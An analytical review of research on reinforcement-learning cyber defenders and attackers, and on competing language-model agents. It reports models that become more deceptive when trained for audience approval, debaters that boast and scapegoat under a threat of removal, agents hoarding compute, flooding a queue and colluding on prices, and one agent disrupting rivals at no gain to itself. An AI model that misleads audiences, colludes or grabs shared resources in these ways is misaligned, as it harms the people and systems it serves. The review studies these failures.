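Such reward values can be quite arbitrary. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) started with a reward from human experts that deducted 20 points for setting up a decoy. They asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to make the defender more proactive, and one of the resulting rewards added 20 points for the same action. The change was deliberate, but neither number measures a decoy's actual drawbacks or benefits.

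### Is the simple reward less risky?

Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards can produce defenders that are both more effective and less risky. This is true in Yawning Titan, where the average score in the worst 5% of cases (lower is better) was 2.87 with the simple positive reward and 6.52 with the dense reward that penalised actions. In MiniCAGE, which is more realistic, the simple positive reward did worse on this measure, scoring 3.11 compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. It also led to more impacts on the operational server, about 28 per 100 episodes compared with about 3.

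The simple reward is less risky in MiniCAGE only if "risk" refers mainly to break-ins on the enterprise subnet. Compared with the standard reward, it led to about 20.5 fewer enterprise escalations per episode but 0.25 more impacts. If only these two kinds of harm count, the standard reward is better for an operator who considers one impact worse than 82 enterprise escalations, which is plausible if an impact stops a factory.

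Scoring both sets of defenders with the standard reward shows a similar trade-off. Defenders trained with the simple positive reward have a better median, −0.97 per step compared with −1.09, but a worse mean, −1.37 compared with −0.99, because they do much worse in bad cases. Bates and colleagues suggest that better tuning might fix this. They also say the best way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the intruder stuck there, which they think would be untenable on a real network.

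Another problem with the comparison is that the defenders trained with the standard reward weren't very good at earning it. Their mean reward of −0.99 per step adds up to −99 over an episode. The best competition entries scored between −11 and −14 against the same scripted attacker, and an entry that used the same basic learning algorithm scored about −17. MiniCAGE isn't identical to the original simulator, but Emerson and colleagues found that six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders got closely matching scores in both.

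Defenders trained on the standard reward can therefore learn a much better defence than these did. The penalties for their 86 restores per episode would alone add up to several times the winner's total penalty. Bates and colleagues mostly used the default training settings, which makes the comparison between rewards fair, but those settings may have suited some rewards less well than others. Training the winning entry's design with each reward would show how much of the difference remains when defenders trained on the standard reward have learned to score well on it.

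*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 25 specialists and also recommends simple rewards. The recommendation cites Bates and colleagues' work, and the two papers share authors, so it isn't independent support. The paper's advice to measure what happens to the network as well as the reward is easier to accept, because the hidden intrusions show how misleading the reward can be.

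### Servers missing from the reward

A reward can also leave out something important. To create such a case, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, added a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server to the CAGE 2 network and excluded all three from the reward. The trained defender earned more reward than any other they tested, but left these servers about as exposed as a defender that only watched the network.

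To correct this without retraining, they mixed the defender's policy with a second policy that favours protecting the three servers:

π = (1 − α) × π_reward + α × π_protect

Suppose the first policy has a 5% probability of restoring the database server and the second has a 45% probability. Setting α to 0.5 gives a probability of 25%. With α at 1, the defender chose protective actions at almost every step but earned less of the original reward.

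Mujtaba and colleagues also tried switching to the second policy only after an attack on one of the three servers. With this switch, the defender chose protective actions on about 52% of steps, hardly more than the 51% from keeping α at 0.5 throughout. When they instead added a bonus during training, the defender chose protective actions on about 91% of steps with 16 hosts, but the effect collapsed in the largest networks they tried.

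One of the goals tested was availability, meaning that legitimate users can reach a service. But the measure credits the defender for preventing or repairing damage by the attacker, and restoring a server counts as a repair even though it interrupts service for a step. A defender could therefore score well on availability while causing a good deal of disruption itself.

### Defenders that shut down their own network

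A defender whose reward counts only the attacker's progress can score well by making the network unusable. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) had to deal with this problem in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, when they added a trainable defender to Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim. The defender could reset machines, block traffic and stop services on a network of ten nodes. Its reward was the negative of the attacker's, so it could have earned close to the maximum of 0 by shutting everything down.

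The defender therefore had to keep 60% of the network available. If it failed, it lost 5,000 points and the game ended. A trained attacker facing no defender earned about 320 points in a whole game, so a shutdown was never worthwhile.

Defenders still locked down the network early in training, and needed at least 300,000 steps to learn to avoid this consistently. Kunz and colleagues describe these lockdowns as accidental. A defender that acted at random broke the rule after about 140 steps on average, in games that could last 2,000 steps.

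Each lockdown also restarted the game, so an attacker training at the same time never got far into the network. After training, this attacker scored only 6 points even with no defender present. When Kunz and colleagues kept the penalty but let the game continue after a lockdown, the attacker's score on the undefended network rose to about 310, or to 118 in another comparison in the same paper. The first defender had looked excellent because it held its opponent to 6 points, but the opponent scored so little only because the defender's mistakes had kept it from learning to attack.

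A heavy-handed defence doesn't necessarily protect the network well. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compared trained and rule-based defenders in an extended version of CAGE 2. A rule-based defender that relied on restoring hosts allowed an average of 837 harmful impacts per game, compared with 964 for a defender that only monitored and 99 for one trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

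### Classifying the over-reaction

Most of this behaviour comes from misspecified objectives. The rewards did not penalise pointless removals, did not count intrusions that ended within a time step, or left out important servers. The agents behaved this way under the conditions they had trained in, so these cases aren't evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

Two cases fit the pattern less well. The CAGE reward penalised unnecessary restores, so the winning defenders' excessive restores were either a precaution or a result of imperfect learning. The early lockdowns in CyberBattleSim were capability failures, since the defenders were heavily penalised for them but hadn't yet learned to keep the network running.

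The harm to users also differs from the instrumental harm in Gathering, where an agent gained apples because its rival was gone. A defender that restores a host gains by evicting the intruder, and the interruption to users is a side effect that earns it nothing. This should make the problem easier to fix, because a penalty for lost service would conflict with the defender's purpose only when evicting an intruder requires an interruption.

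Such a penalty requires the simulation to include users whose work the defender can interrupt. Hicks and colleagues warn that without simulated users, a defender may learn to protect the network in ways that seriously disrupt normal traffic. The risk grows as simulators offer more drastic actions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), for example, adds an action that cuts a host off from the rest of the network.

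There seems to be no documented case of a learned defender shutting down or seriously damaging a working network. The evidence that learned defenders over-react comes only from simulated and emulated networks, and the emulated ones are closer to real conditions because their machines run real software. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that some defensive actions turned emulated machines off and that such actions could have unintended side effects. *SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical defender that mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware and isolates a critical server. It also mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example of security software disrupting services, but makes clear that no autonomous defender caused it.

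## Network defenders facing attackers they were not trained on

KataGo's weakness stayed hidden until researchers trained an opponent to look for it. Network defenders may well have similar weaknesses, since most have practised against only a few scripted attackers. The winner of the first CAGE competition, described in *Beyond CAGE* (2022), had one policy trained against each of two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, and a third policy that only chose between them.

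Suppose a scripted attacker always moves to the same server on step 10. A defender that always restores this server on step 11 can score as well as one that detects the intrusion, and nothing in training favours detection. If an attacker waited three extra steps, it would beat the defender that relies on timing but not the one that detects intrusions.

*Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (McDonald, 2023) argues that a defender trained against a fixed opponent will almost certainly learn to rely on the opponent's mistakes, because such an opponent is unlikely to choose the best actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a UK defence research programme, where defenders overfitted to hard-coded attackers.

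### An attacker trained against one defender

*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's project at the University of Edinburgh, trained a defender on the CAGE 2 network and then froze it. An attacker practised against this defender for 2 million steps, making the attacker an adversarial policy like the ones that beat KataGo. It earned rewards for gaining control of hosts and, above all, for disrupting the operational server. Meijer then ran 1,000 games of 100 steps with each attacker.

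| Attacker | Defender's average reward | Games in which the attacker got root access to the operational server | Games without disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

When games lasted 150 steps, only 49.4% passed without disruption from the trained attacker, so the defender had sometimes succeeded in shorter games because time ran out.

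The trained attacker used the same kinds of action as the scripts, but less methodically. It varied its route and drew the defender towards machines that no longer mattered to the attack. Meijer calls this deception, based on sample games, but found it hard to tell during training whether odd moves were diversions or poor play. About 7% of the final attacker's actions were invalid. Blocking the apparent diversions and measuring any drop in the attacker's win rate would help to show whether they served a purpose.

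The defender wasn't especially strong. It scored −23.4 against B-line, while the CAGE 2 winner scored about −14, although Meijer's tests, unlike the original competition's, included simulated users. Meijer wondered whether the winning entries would be even more vulnerable because they were more specialised.

### Attackers with new actions

At least one of these defenders was vulnerable. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained attackers against CardiffUni, which won CAGE 2, and against KEEP, which was designed to cope with different network layouts. CardiffUni has separate policies for the B-line and Meander attackers, and a hand-written rule for choosing between them.

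Some of the attackers had new actions. One was flooding a host with traffic, and the other was a stealthy break-in that the defender's monitoring detected 10% of the time instead of 95%. Nobody had written scripts that used these actions, so the attackers had to learn how to use them.

The researchers call their method ARLBT, for adversarial reinforcement learning with behaviour trees. The standard CAGE reward gives an attacker little guidance through a long attack, so ARLBT adds a behaviour tree, which works here like a checklist. The attacker earns reward for flooding at least three hosts, if it can, then for reaching the enterprise subnet, reaching the operational server and repeatedly disrupting it. The full version also shows the attacker which stage it has reached. The defender stays fixed while the attacker trains for 500 rounds of 25 games.

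Potteiger and colleagues measured an attacker's success as the share of time steps on which it disrupted the operational server. The B-line and Meander attackers scored 0% against both defenders, CardiffUni and KEEP. ARLBT attackers with no new actions scored 66% against CardiffUni and 0% against KEEP, but one with both new actions scored 63% against KEEP.

The researchers then trained KEEP further against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They left out CardiffUni because its hand-written rule didn't suit the method. KEEP's average rewards before and after this training were:

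| New attacker actions | Against the learned attacker | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 → −35.9 | −14.9 → −17.8 | −16.8 → −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 → −21.3 | −14.9 → −19.1 | −16.8 → −21.5 |
| Stealthy break-in | −757.5 → −55.2 | −14.9 → −24.9 | −16.8 → −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 → −39.7 | −14.9 → −21.2 | −16.8 → −18.8 |

KEEP retained most of its performance against the old attackers. They still never disrupted the operational server, though KEEP's penalties against them grew by 12% to 67%. Potteiger and colleagues call the decrease in performance marginal, which is fair compared with the hundreds of points KEEP recovered elsewhere. But a defender that usually meets familiar attackers would receive these larger penalties in most games.

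The study did not include a new attacker trained against the adapted KEEP. Gleave and colleagues found new weaknesses in their retrained runner by training a new attacker against it. Without that test, it is unclear whether KEEP learned a better general defence or a third script.

### Training both sides in turn

The obvious next step is to keep going, with each side training against the other's latest policies. If both sides simply learn at once, they can fall into what McDonald calls a strategic cycle, returning to the same tactics again and again because the best reply keeps changing. Policy-space response oracles reduce this risk by keeping the old policies. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe one cycle in three steps:

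1. Simulate games between every attacker and every defender in the current pools to estimate their average payoffs.
2. Find an equilibrium, which tells each side how often to use each of its policies.
3. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, and add it to the pool.

In this invented example, each side has two policies, and the attacker's payoff is the damage it does per game:

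| | Attacker A1 | Attacker A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender D1 | 10 | 90 |
| Defender D2 | 30 | 10 |

At equilibrium, the defender uses D1 in 20% of games and D2 in 80%. A1 then does 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 damage, and A2 does 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26. Suppose the third step produces an attacker, A3, that does 40 damage against this mixture. Switching to A3 gains the attacker 14 damage, so the defender's exploitability is at least 14. A3 joins the pool and the next cycle begins. Training stops when neither side's new policy is an improvement.

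The third step can use reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of attackers against the defender's mixture. The rest of the cycle is the same either way.

The first step takes the most simulation because ten policies on each side make 100 pairs, and each pair needs many games. Lanier and colleagues therefore mainly simulate the pairs that the equilibrium depends on and use a trained model to predict the results for the others.

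Miles's poster *AI vs. AI*, from the consultancy Frazer-Nash, gives exploitability figures for a system of this kind developed by BAE Systems. It appears to be based on *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025), which Miles co-wrote. In both, several learning methods supply new policies.

| Simulator | How the attacker learned | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
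|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | Reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The simulators score games differently, so the two rows can't be compared. The poster doesn't report error ranges or the number of training runs.

True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current strategy and gain nothing. The −12.50 means that the best reply the search found did 12.5 points worse than the attacker's existing strategy. Miles accurately defines a result of zero or below as a failure to find a better reply, but the label "red unable to win" overstates this result.

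An approximate best response is the strongest reply that a particular search finds. If it beats the defender, the weakness is real, at least in the simulator, but like any trained attacker it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The CardiffUni result shows how much this bound depends on the search. An attacker trained with the standard CAGE reward disrupted the server on only 3% of steps, while the ARLBT attacker disrupted it on 66% with the same actions. Testing only the first attacker would have made the defender look nearly safe. Using several learning methods makes this mistake less likely, but they could all miss the same weakness.

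### Five defenders on one network

In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) designed CAGE Challenge 4 to test teams of learning defenders. Five defenders protect a network with a headquarters and two deployed sites. Four of them each protect one zone, and the fifth protects the three headquarters zones. The attacker starts in a contractor's network. The number of machines changes from game to game, so a defender can't memorise the layout.

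Simulated users work on the network and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The defenders share a reward that falls when users can't work or reach a service, or when the attacker disrupts a system. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the defenders can cause these interruptions themselves by blocking traffic or by restoring a host, which takes five steps.

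Learned teams did reasonably well. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a team of five independently trained defenders came fifth in the competition, the best result for an entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reran two learned teams and reported average scores of about −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert; a team that does nothing scores −6,593.

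Both teams did much worse when Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker's priorities. The new attacker had the same actions available, but it took full control of hosts faster, returned more often to hosts it already controlled and spent more time doing damage. On matched games, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843.

The new attacker would do more damage to any defender, so not all of this loss is overfitting. But judging by the researchers' figures, a hand-written defender that could see every intrusion would score about −275 against this attacker. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable, at least for a defender with better information than the learned teams had.

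There seems to be no documented case of one CAGE 4 defender undoing a teammate's work, but researchers do report less direct difficulties. Under a shared reward, a defender loses points for its teammates' failures, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues instead rewarded each defender for its own zone, and the teams did worse. Defenders with less to do received too little feedback. Letting defenders send each other short messages brought no significant benefit, and one type of message made them perform worse.

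The clearest interference was between the defenders and a simple supervisor that Rice and colleagues added, which could see every intrusion and ordered restores. The simulator silently ignores any order sent to a defender that is still carrying out its previous action. Against the more destructive attacker, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL took effect. Making the supervisor wait until a defender was free improved KEEP's score by 173 points and H-MARL's by 316.

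The simulator also deducts a point for each restore order that it ignores, even though ignored orders have no effect on the network. When the researchers switched off the check that stops H-MARL from sending orders while busy, H-MARL's score fell by 146 points, although its defenders carried out the same actions.

Teams of defenders did better than single defenders in a simulation of a ship's control system that Miles, Farmer and colleagues describe. Two defenders settled into different roles, with one containing infections and the other removing them.

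### Did the contest harm the network's users?

Training attackers and defenders together could lead to harmful escalation if attackers learned to provoke drastic responses and defenders learned to respond drastically sooner. Published studies mostly show stronger play instead, but few measure the effects on users.

Meijer's attacker forced the defender to restore more hosts, which would interrupt people's work. The attacker was not directly rewarded for this, so any benefit to it came from the time the defender wasted. The competition was one-sided, however, because the defender could not adapt to the attacker.

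In ARLBT, the attacker and defender both trained, one after the other. The attacker flooded hosts, but the behaviour tree explicitly rewarded flooding, so this harm was specified rather than an unexpected result of competition. The adapted KEEP doesn't seem to have restored hosts constantly. Each restore carries a penalty of 1, so its average reward of −39.7 against the attacker with both new actions allows at most 39 restores in 100 steps, and probably far fewer. However, the defender's reward, as Potteiger and colleagues describe it, has no penalty for a flooded host, so a defender could score well while users faced a lot of disruption.

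CAGE 4 is more useful here because it counts users' lost work. KEEP ordered about 77 restores per 500-step game against the usual attacker and about 74 against the more destructive one. H-MARL's count rose only from 37 to 41. The much larger losses therefore came from the attacker's damage, not from a heavier defence. But neither team had trained against the new attacker, so these results can't show how such training would have changed them. A better test would continue joint training for many cycles and measure after each cycle how much work users complete with no attacker present.

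### Lost skill or wrong goal?

Most of the defenders' failures are capability failures. KEEP could hardly respond to break-ins that its monitoring missed, and CardiffUni's rule for choosing a policy was designed for two particular attackers. Neither showed any sign of competently pursuing a different goal.

Meijer's defender is a better candidate for goal misgeneralisation. The scripted attackers advance through the network in a fairly orderly way, so the newest alert probably often marked the greatest danger. A defender that responded to the newest alert would then have done almost as well in training as one that protected the operational server, but the two would have acted differently when the trained attacker created diversions. However, Meijer's defender often restored the operational server just in time, which a defender that only chased the newest alert might not have done. Showing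 Meijer's defender an old alert on the server and a new one on an unimportant machine would be a more direct test.

The attackers did what their rewards favoured. Diverting a defender is instrumental harm because it increases the attacker's reward only by making the rest of the attack easier.

### Do defenders need learning attackers?

Researchers haven't settled whether training defenders against attackers that learn is worth the effort. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) recommended finding out whether defenders need such attackers at all.

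The main argument for training attackers instead of scripting them is that human experts are too scarce and expensive to write the necessary range of attacks. Miles makes this point and adds that a military defender may have to work where nobody can retrain it. Hicks and colleagues also recommend training attackers and defenders together, because defenders trained against fixed attackers can fail against different ones.

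Sceptics can object that repeatedly searching for best responses takes a lot of computation, as Palmer and colleagues say, and that every new attacker is only as realistic as its simulator. Meijer had to repair parts of CAGE 2 that had worked well enough for scripted attackers but gave a learning attacker false information about which hosts it controlled. Scripted attackers can also reveal a lot without any learning. Rice and colleagues exposed a sixfold loss by changing an existing script by hand.

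There is a strong case for testing defenders against learning attackers. The scripted attackers B-line and Meander never disrupted the server that CardiffUni was protecting, but a learned attacker with the same actions disrupted it on most steps. The case for training defenders against learning attackers is weaker, because none of these experiments compares learning attackers with an equally large and varied set of scripts. To make this comparison, researchers could train two identical defenders for the same number of games, one against learning attackers and the other against hundreds of randomly altered scripts, and then train a new attacker against each defender.

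## Language models competing for votes, customers and resources

Agents trained to attack or defend networks learn nearly everything in a simulator, whereas a language model enters a contest after training on a vast amount of human writing and further training by its developer. If it then misleads an audience or takes more than its share of a computer's resources, it may have learned this from the contest, or the contest may only have prompted behaviour it had already learned. One way to find out is to train a model on the results of a contest and compare it with the original model.

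In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran this experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title alludes to an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

### Training on an audience's choices

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to persuade people while staying true to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

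During training, the model wrote two drafts for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty different people, who read both drafts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. El and Zou adjusted the model to make the majority's favourite more probable, by minimising the average of

−log π(m | a)

Here a is the source item, m is the winning draft together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π is the probability the model assigns to m. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each of the twenty people thought of the drafts. This could help the model learn which parts of a pitch worked.

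Selection can favour lying even though neither method rewards it directly. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a false claim, and such a draft beats an honest one 60% of the time. Then about 3.9% of pairs contain exactly one false draft and 0.04% contain two, so false drafts make up 0.039 × 0.6 + 0.0004, or about 2.4%, of the winners. A model that learned to imitate the winners perfectly would make about a fifth more false claims than before.

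The table gives El and Zou's results for text feedback. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misrepresentation or disinformation | Other flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | Not measured |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | Not measured |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | Populism: 26.69% → 29.87% |
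| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | Populism: 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | Unsafe encouragement: 0.98% → 1.37% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the news article gave the toll as at least 78.

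Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The number of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49, while Llama won more often on the same task and invented fewer figures. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from different training methods, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

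### Film characters as voters

The simulated people were characters from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but the pattern of harmful content changed. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. A model can therefore learn to please an audience without inventing more figures, and how much it invents seems to depend partly on the audience.

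The automated grading is another weakness. The check for disinformation tested only whether a message contained numbers that were not in the source. It would flag a correct figure from outside the source and miss a false claim with no number in it. The check for populism searched for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a faithful summary of a combative candidate's biography might well contain.

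The grader agreed with human labels on 88 of the 100 examples El and Zou checked. That sample had equal numbers of good and bad messages for each check, but in the experiment the grader flagged fewer than 3% of sales pitches. At such low rates, a false alarm on one honest pitch in a hundred would distort the results, and ten honest examples are too few to detect that. El and Zou repeated the grading three times but trained each model only once per set-up, so their error ranges don't include variation between training runs.

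In a test of Llama's sales pitches, 38 people compared pairs of descriptions for 49 products and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result and is good evidence that the trained model's pitches are also more persuasive to real people. El and Zou acknowledge that people who could check a product for themselves might punish false claims, so the test provides little evidence about deception.

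### What the contest contributed

Both drafts in each training contest came from the same model, so the harm fell on the audience and no rival lost anything. This is closer to a shop testing two advertisements than to two shops competing for a customer. El and Zou could isolate the effect of competition by asking the audience to rate one draft at a time. If deception rose just as much, training for approval would be enough to explain the increase.

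In either case the objective is misspecified. Training scored drafts only by whether the audience preferred them, not by whether they were true, although the instructions required both. The obvious explanation is that false claims attracted votes, but the evidence is indirect. El and Zou found that win rates and harmful content rose together in eight of ten combinations of model and type of harm, but each comparison includes only the untrained model and its two trained versions. Counting false claims in the winning and losing drafts would test the explanation directly.

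### Debaters threatened with removal

Most studies of competing language models change only the prompt. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debate a task over several rounds. In each round, every model read the debate so far and proposed an answer. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would get no benefits and "will be removed from the platform". They also told the models that completing the task came first.

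Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on flattery, inflammatory tone, boasting and attacks on opponents. The over-competition score is the average of the four. For example, persuasive essays written under the threat scored 0.13, 1.62, 1.80 and 1.17, which average 1.18.

| Task | Measure | No threat | Threat | Threat with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | Accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
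| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Factuality is the average score of an answer's claims when checked against web searches, where a true claim scores 1, a partly true one 0.5 and a false one 0. The threat affected essays and proposals much more than factual questions, perhaps because a debater has less to gain from boasting when an answer is plainly right or wrong. In the essay task, the share of debates that drifted off topic also rose, from 14.7% to 80.7%.

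The fair judge was another model that scored every proposal after each round and suggested improvements. It reduced over-competition in all three tasks but halved accuracy on the factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard questions require. The judge's instructions also did not include the correct answers, so the debaters may have followed bad advice.

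In another version, the debaters voted each round on whose proposal was worst. Their votes became more self-interested as more debaters were eliminated. In the essay task, the score for scapegoating (criticising an opponent to protect oneself) rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third, and the score for openly wanting to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80.

Debaters could behave this way without the "survival instinct" that Ma and colleagues name their prompt after. The prompt also includes a rule that only one proposal can win, so a debater trying only to get its proposal adopted has reason to praise it. Removing the threat of elimination but keeping the single-winner rule would show how much the threat matters.

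### What a prompt can reveal

The debate brought out a tendency to boast that the models already had from earlier training, since nothing in the debate changed their weights. Human writing contains plenty of boastful debaters and people fighting to avoid elimination, and a model trained to predict such writing has learned how they tend to talk.

A model can adapt during a conversation, as the rise in scapegoating suggests, but the adaptation is lost when the conversation is deleted. El and Zou's models kept their new behaviour and showed it with products they hadn't seen in training, under the same instructions as before. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore better evidence that competition can train models to behave harmfully, even though its effects are smaller.

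It is also hard to tell whether a prompted model's failure comes from a misspecified objective or from goal misgeneralisation, because this depends on what the feedback rewarded when its developers trained it. If the developers consistently rewarded honest discussion, and the model boasted only under a kind of threat absent from its training, this could be goal misgeneralisation. If human raters tended to prefer confident self-praise, the objective was misspecified. Repeating the experiment on an open model with published training data could help to distinguish the two.

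### Five agents and one server

Prompted models can also compete for something more concrete than approval. In one of the games in Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. They produced images, text, video, code and speech, and each did better work with more power. In every round, each agent requested between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut them all:

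units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If one of them requests 8, the total is 24, and that agent gets 8 × (20/24)² = 5.6 units while the others get 2.8. If all five request 8, each gets only 2, and half of the server's power is wasted. Requesting 8 gives an agent more power whatever the others do, so an agent that seeks to maximise only its own power faces a prisoner's dilemma, much like the agents that disabled each other when food was scarce.

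Huang and colleagues gave the agents two goals, doing good work and staying within the server's capacity, and tested three prompts. The first prioritised the agent's own work, the second prioritised the capacity limit, and the third didn't rank the goals. Agents wasted less power under the second and third prompts than under the first, but none of the prompts eliminated the overuse, even though the agents received a report on allocations and cuts after each round.

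The result for the prompt that put capacity first is the most interesting, because five requests of 4 units would certainly have met that goal. Huang and colleagues report that some agents refused to lower their requests and counted on others to do so. Poor coordination may also have contributed, since the agents couldn't discuss who should request less and a video agent could reasonably expect to need more power than a text agent. The experiment had only three repetitions of five rounds for each prompt.

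In another of their games, three agents queued for a single processor. Each had a six-hour job and then a four-hour one, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that finished a job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, agent A moved C, which was last in the queue, and never B, which was next. C often moved A to the front in return. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use up all 20 affordable hours, and B could not finish.

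A's stated reasons included forming an alliance, which served its interests. But in some trials, A noted that its profit would be the same either way and added, "This introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me." In those trials, A chose to disrupt its rivals without expecting to gain from it, which is unusual among the cases of competitive harm.

Huang and colleagues count B's exclusion as a failure, but the alliance let two agents finish their work, and none would have finished under the plain queue. Three six-hour jobs would have used 18 of the cheap hours, leaving too few for anyone's second job, and no agent could have afforded the later price. When the researchers charged $80 for each favour, the alliance broke up sooner and only A could finish. That result looks better on their measure of monopolisation but worse for getting the work done.

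### A flooded queue

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a more extreme rush for a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. Without any way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

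Each agent had a reason to flood the system with requests. If the system picks requests more or less at random, an agent that submits twice as many roughly doubles its chances, and one that holds back while the others speed up reduces its own. The figures don't show how much work was lost because of the flood. If the system could have run only 117 jobs anyway, the agents wasted requests but lost no work.

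Anthropic emphasises a different cause: agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to a branch of a software project. A population of similar agents can therefore all make the same mistake at once, where people would have made different choices.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows this effect in a case that selfishness can't explain. Nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services: A, which could complete six jobs, or B, which could complete two. After learning that A had recently completed a job, all nine agents chose A in all 24 trials of one set-up, so three jobs failed while B went unused. A selfish agent that expected this would have chosen B, where it was certain to succeed, instead of A, where its chance was six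 in nine. Even identical agents could have completed about 7.4 jobs on average, instead of 6, if each had chosen at random with a three-in-four chance of picking A.

### Sellers that stopped competing

Similar incentives can also make agents cooperate too much. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game. The agents sell the same good, pay the same wholesale price and try to maximise profit. Buyers choose the cheapest offer.

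Suppose the good costs each of three sellers 10 per unit, and there are 30 buyers per round. If all three charge 15, each sells to 10 buyers and makes 50. A seller that drops its price to 14 takes all 30 buyers and makes 120, so its rivals have to cut their prices too, and competition pushes the price down towards 10. But if the game repeats, a seller can expect its rivals to respond to a price cut. It makes 500 over ten rounds at 15, but only 120 if it undercuts them for one round and then sells at cost for nine, so keeping the price up can be in every seller's interest.

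When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Even without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

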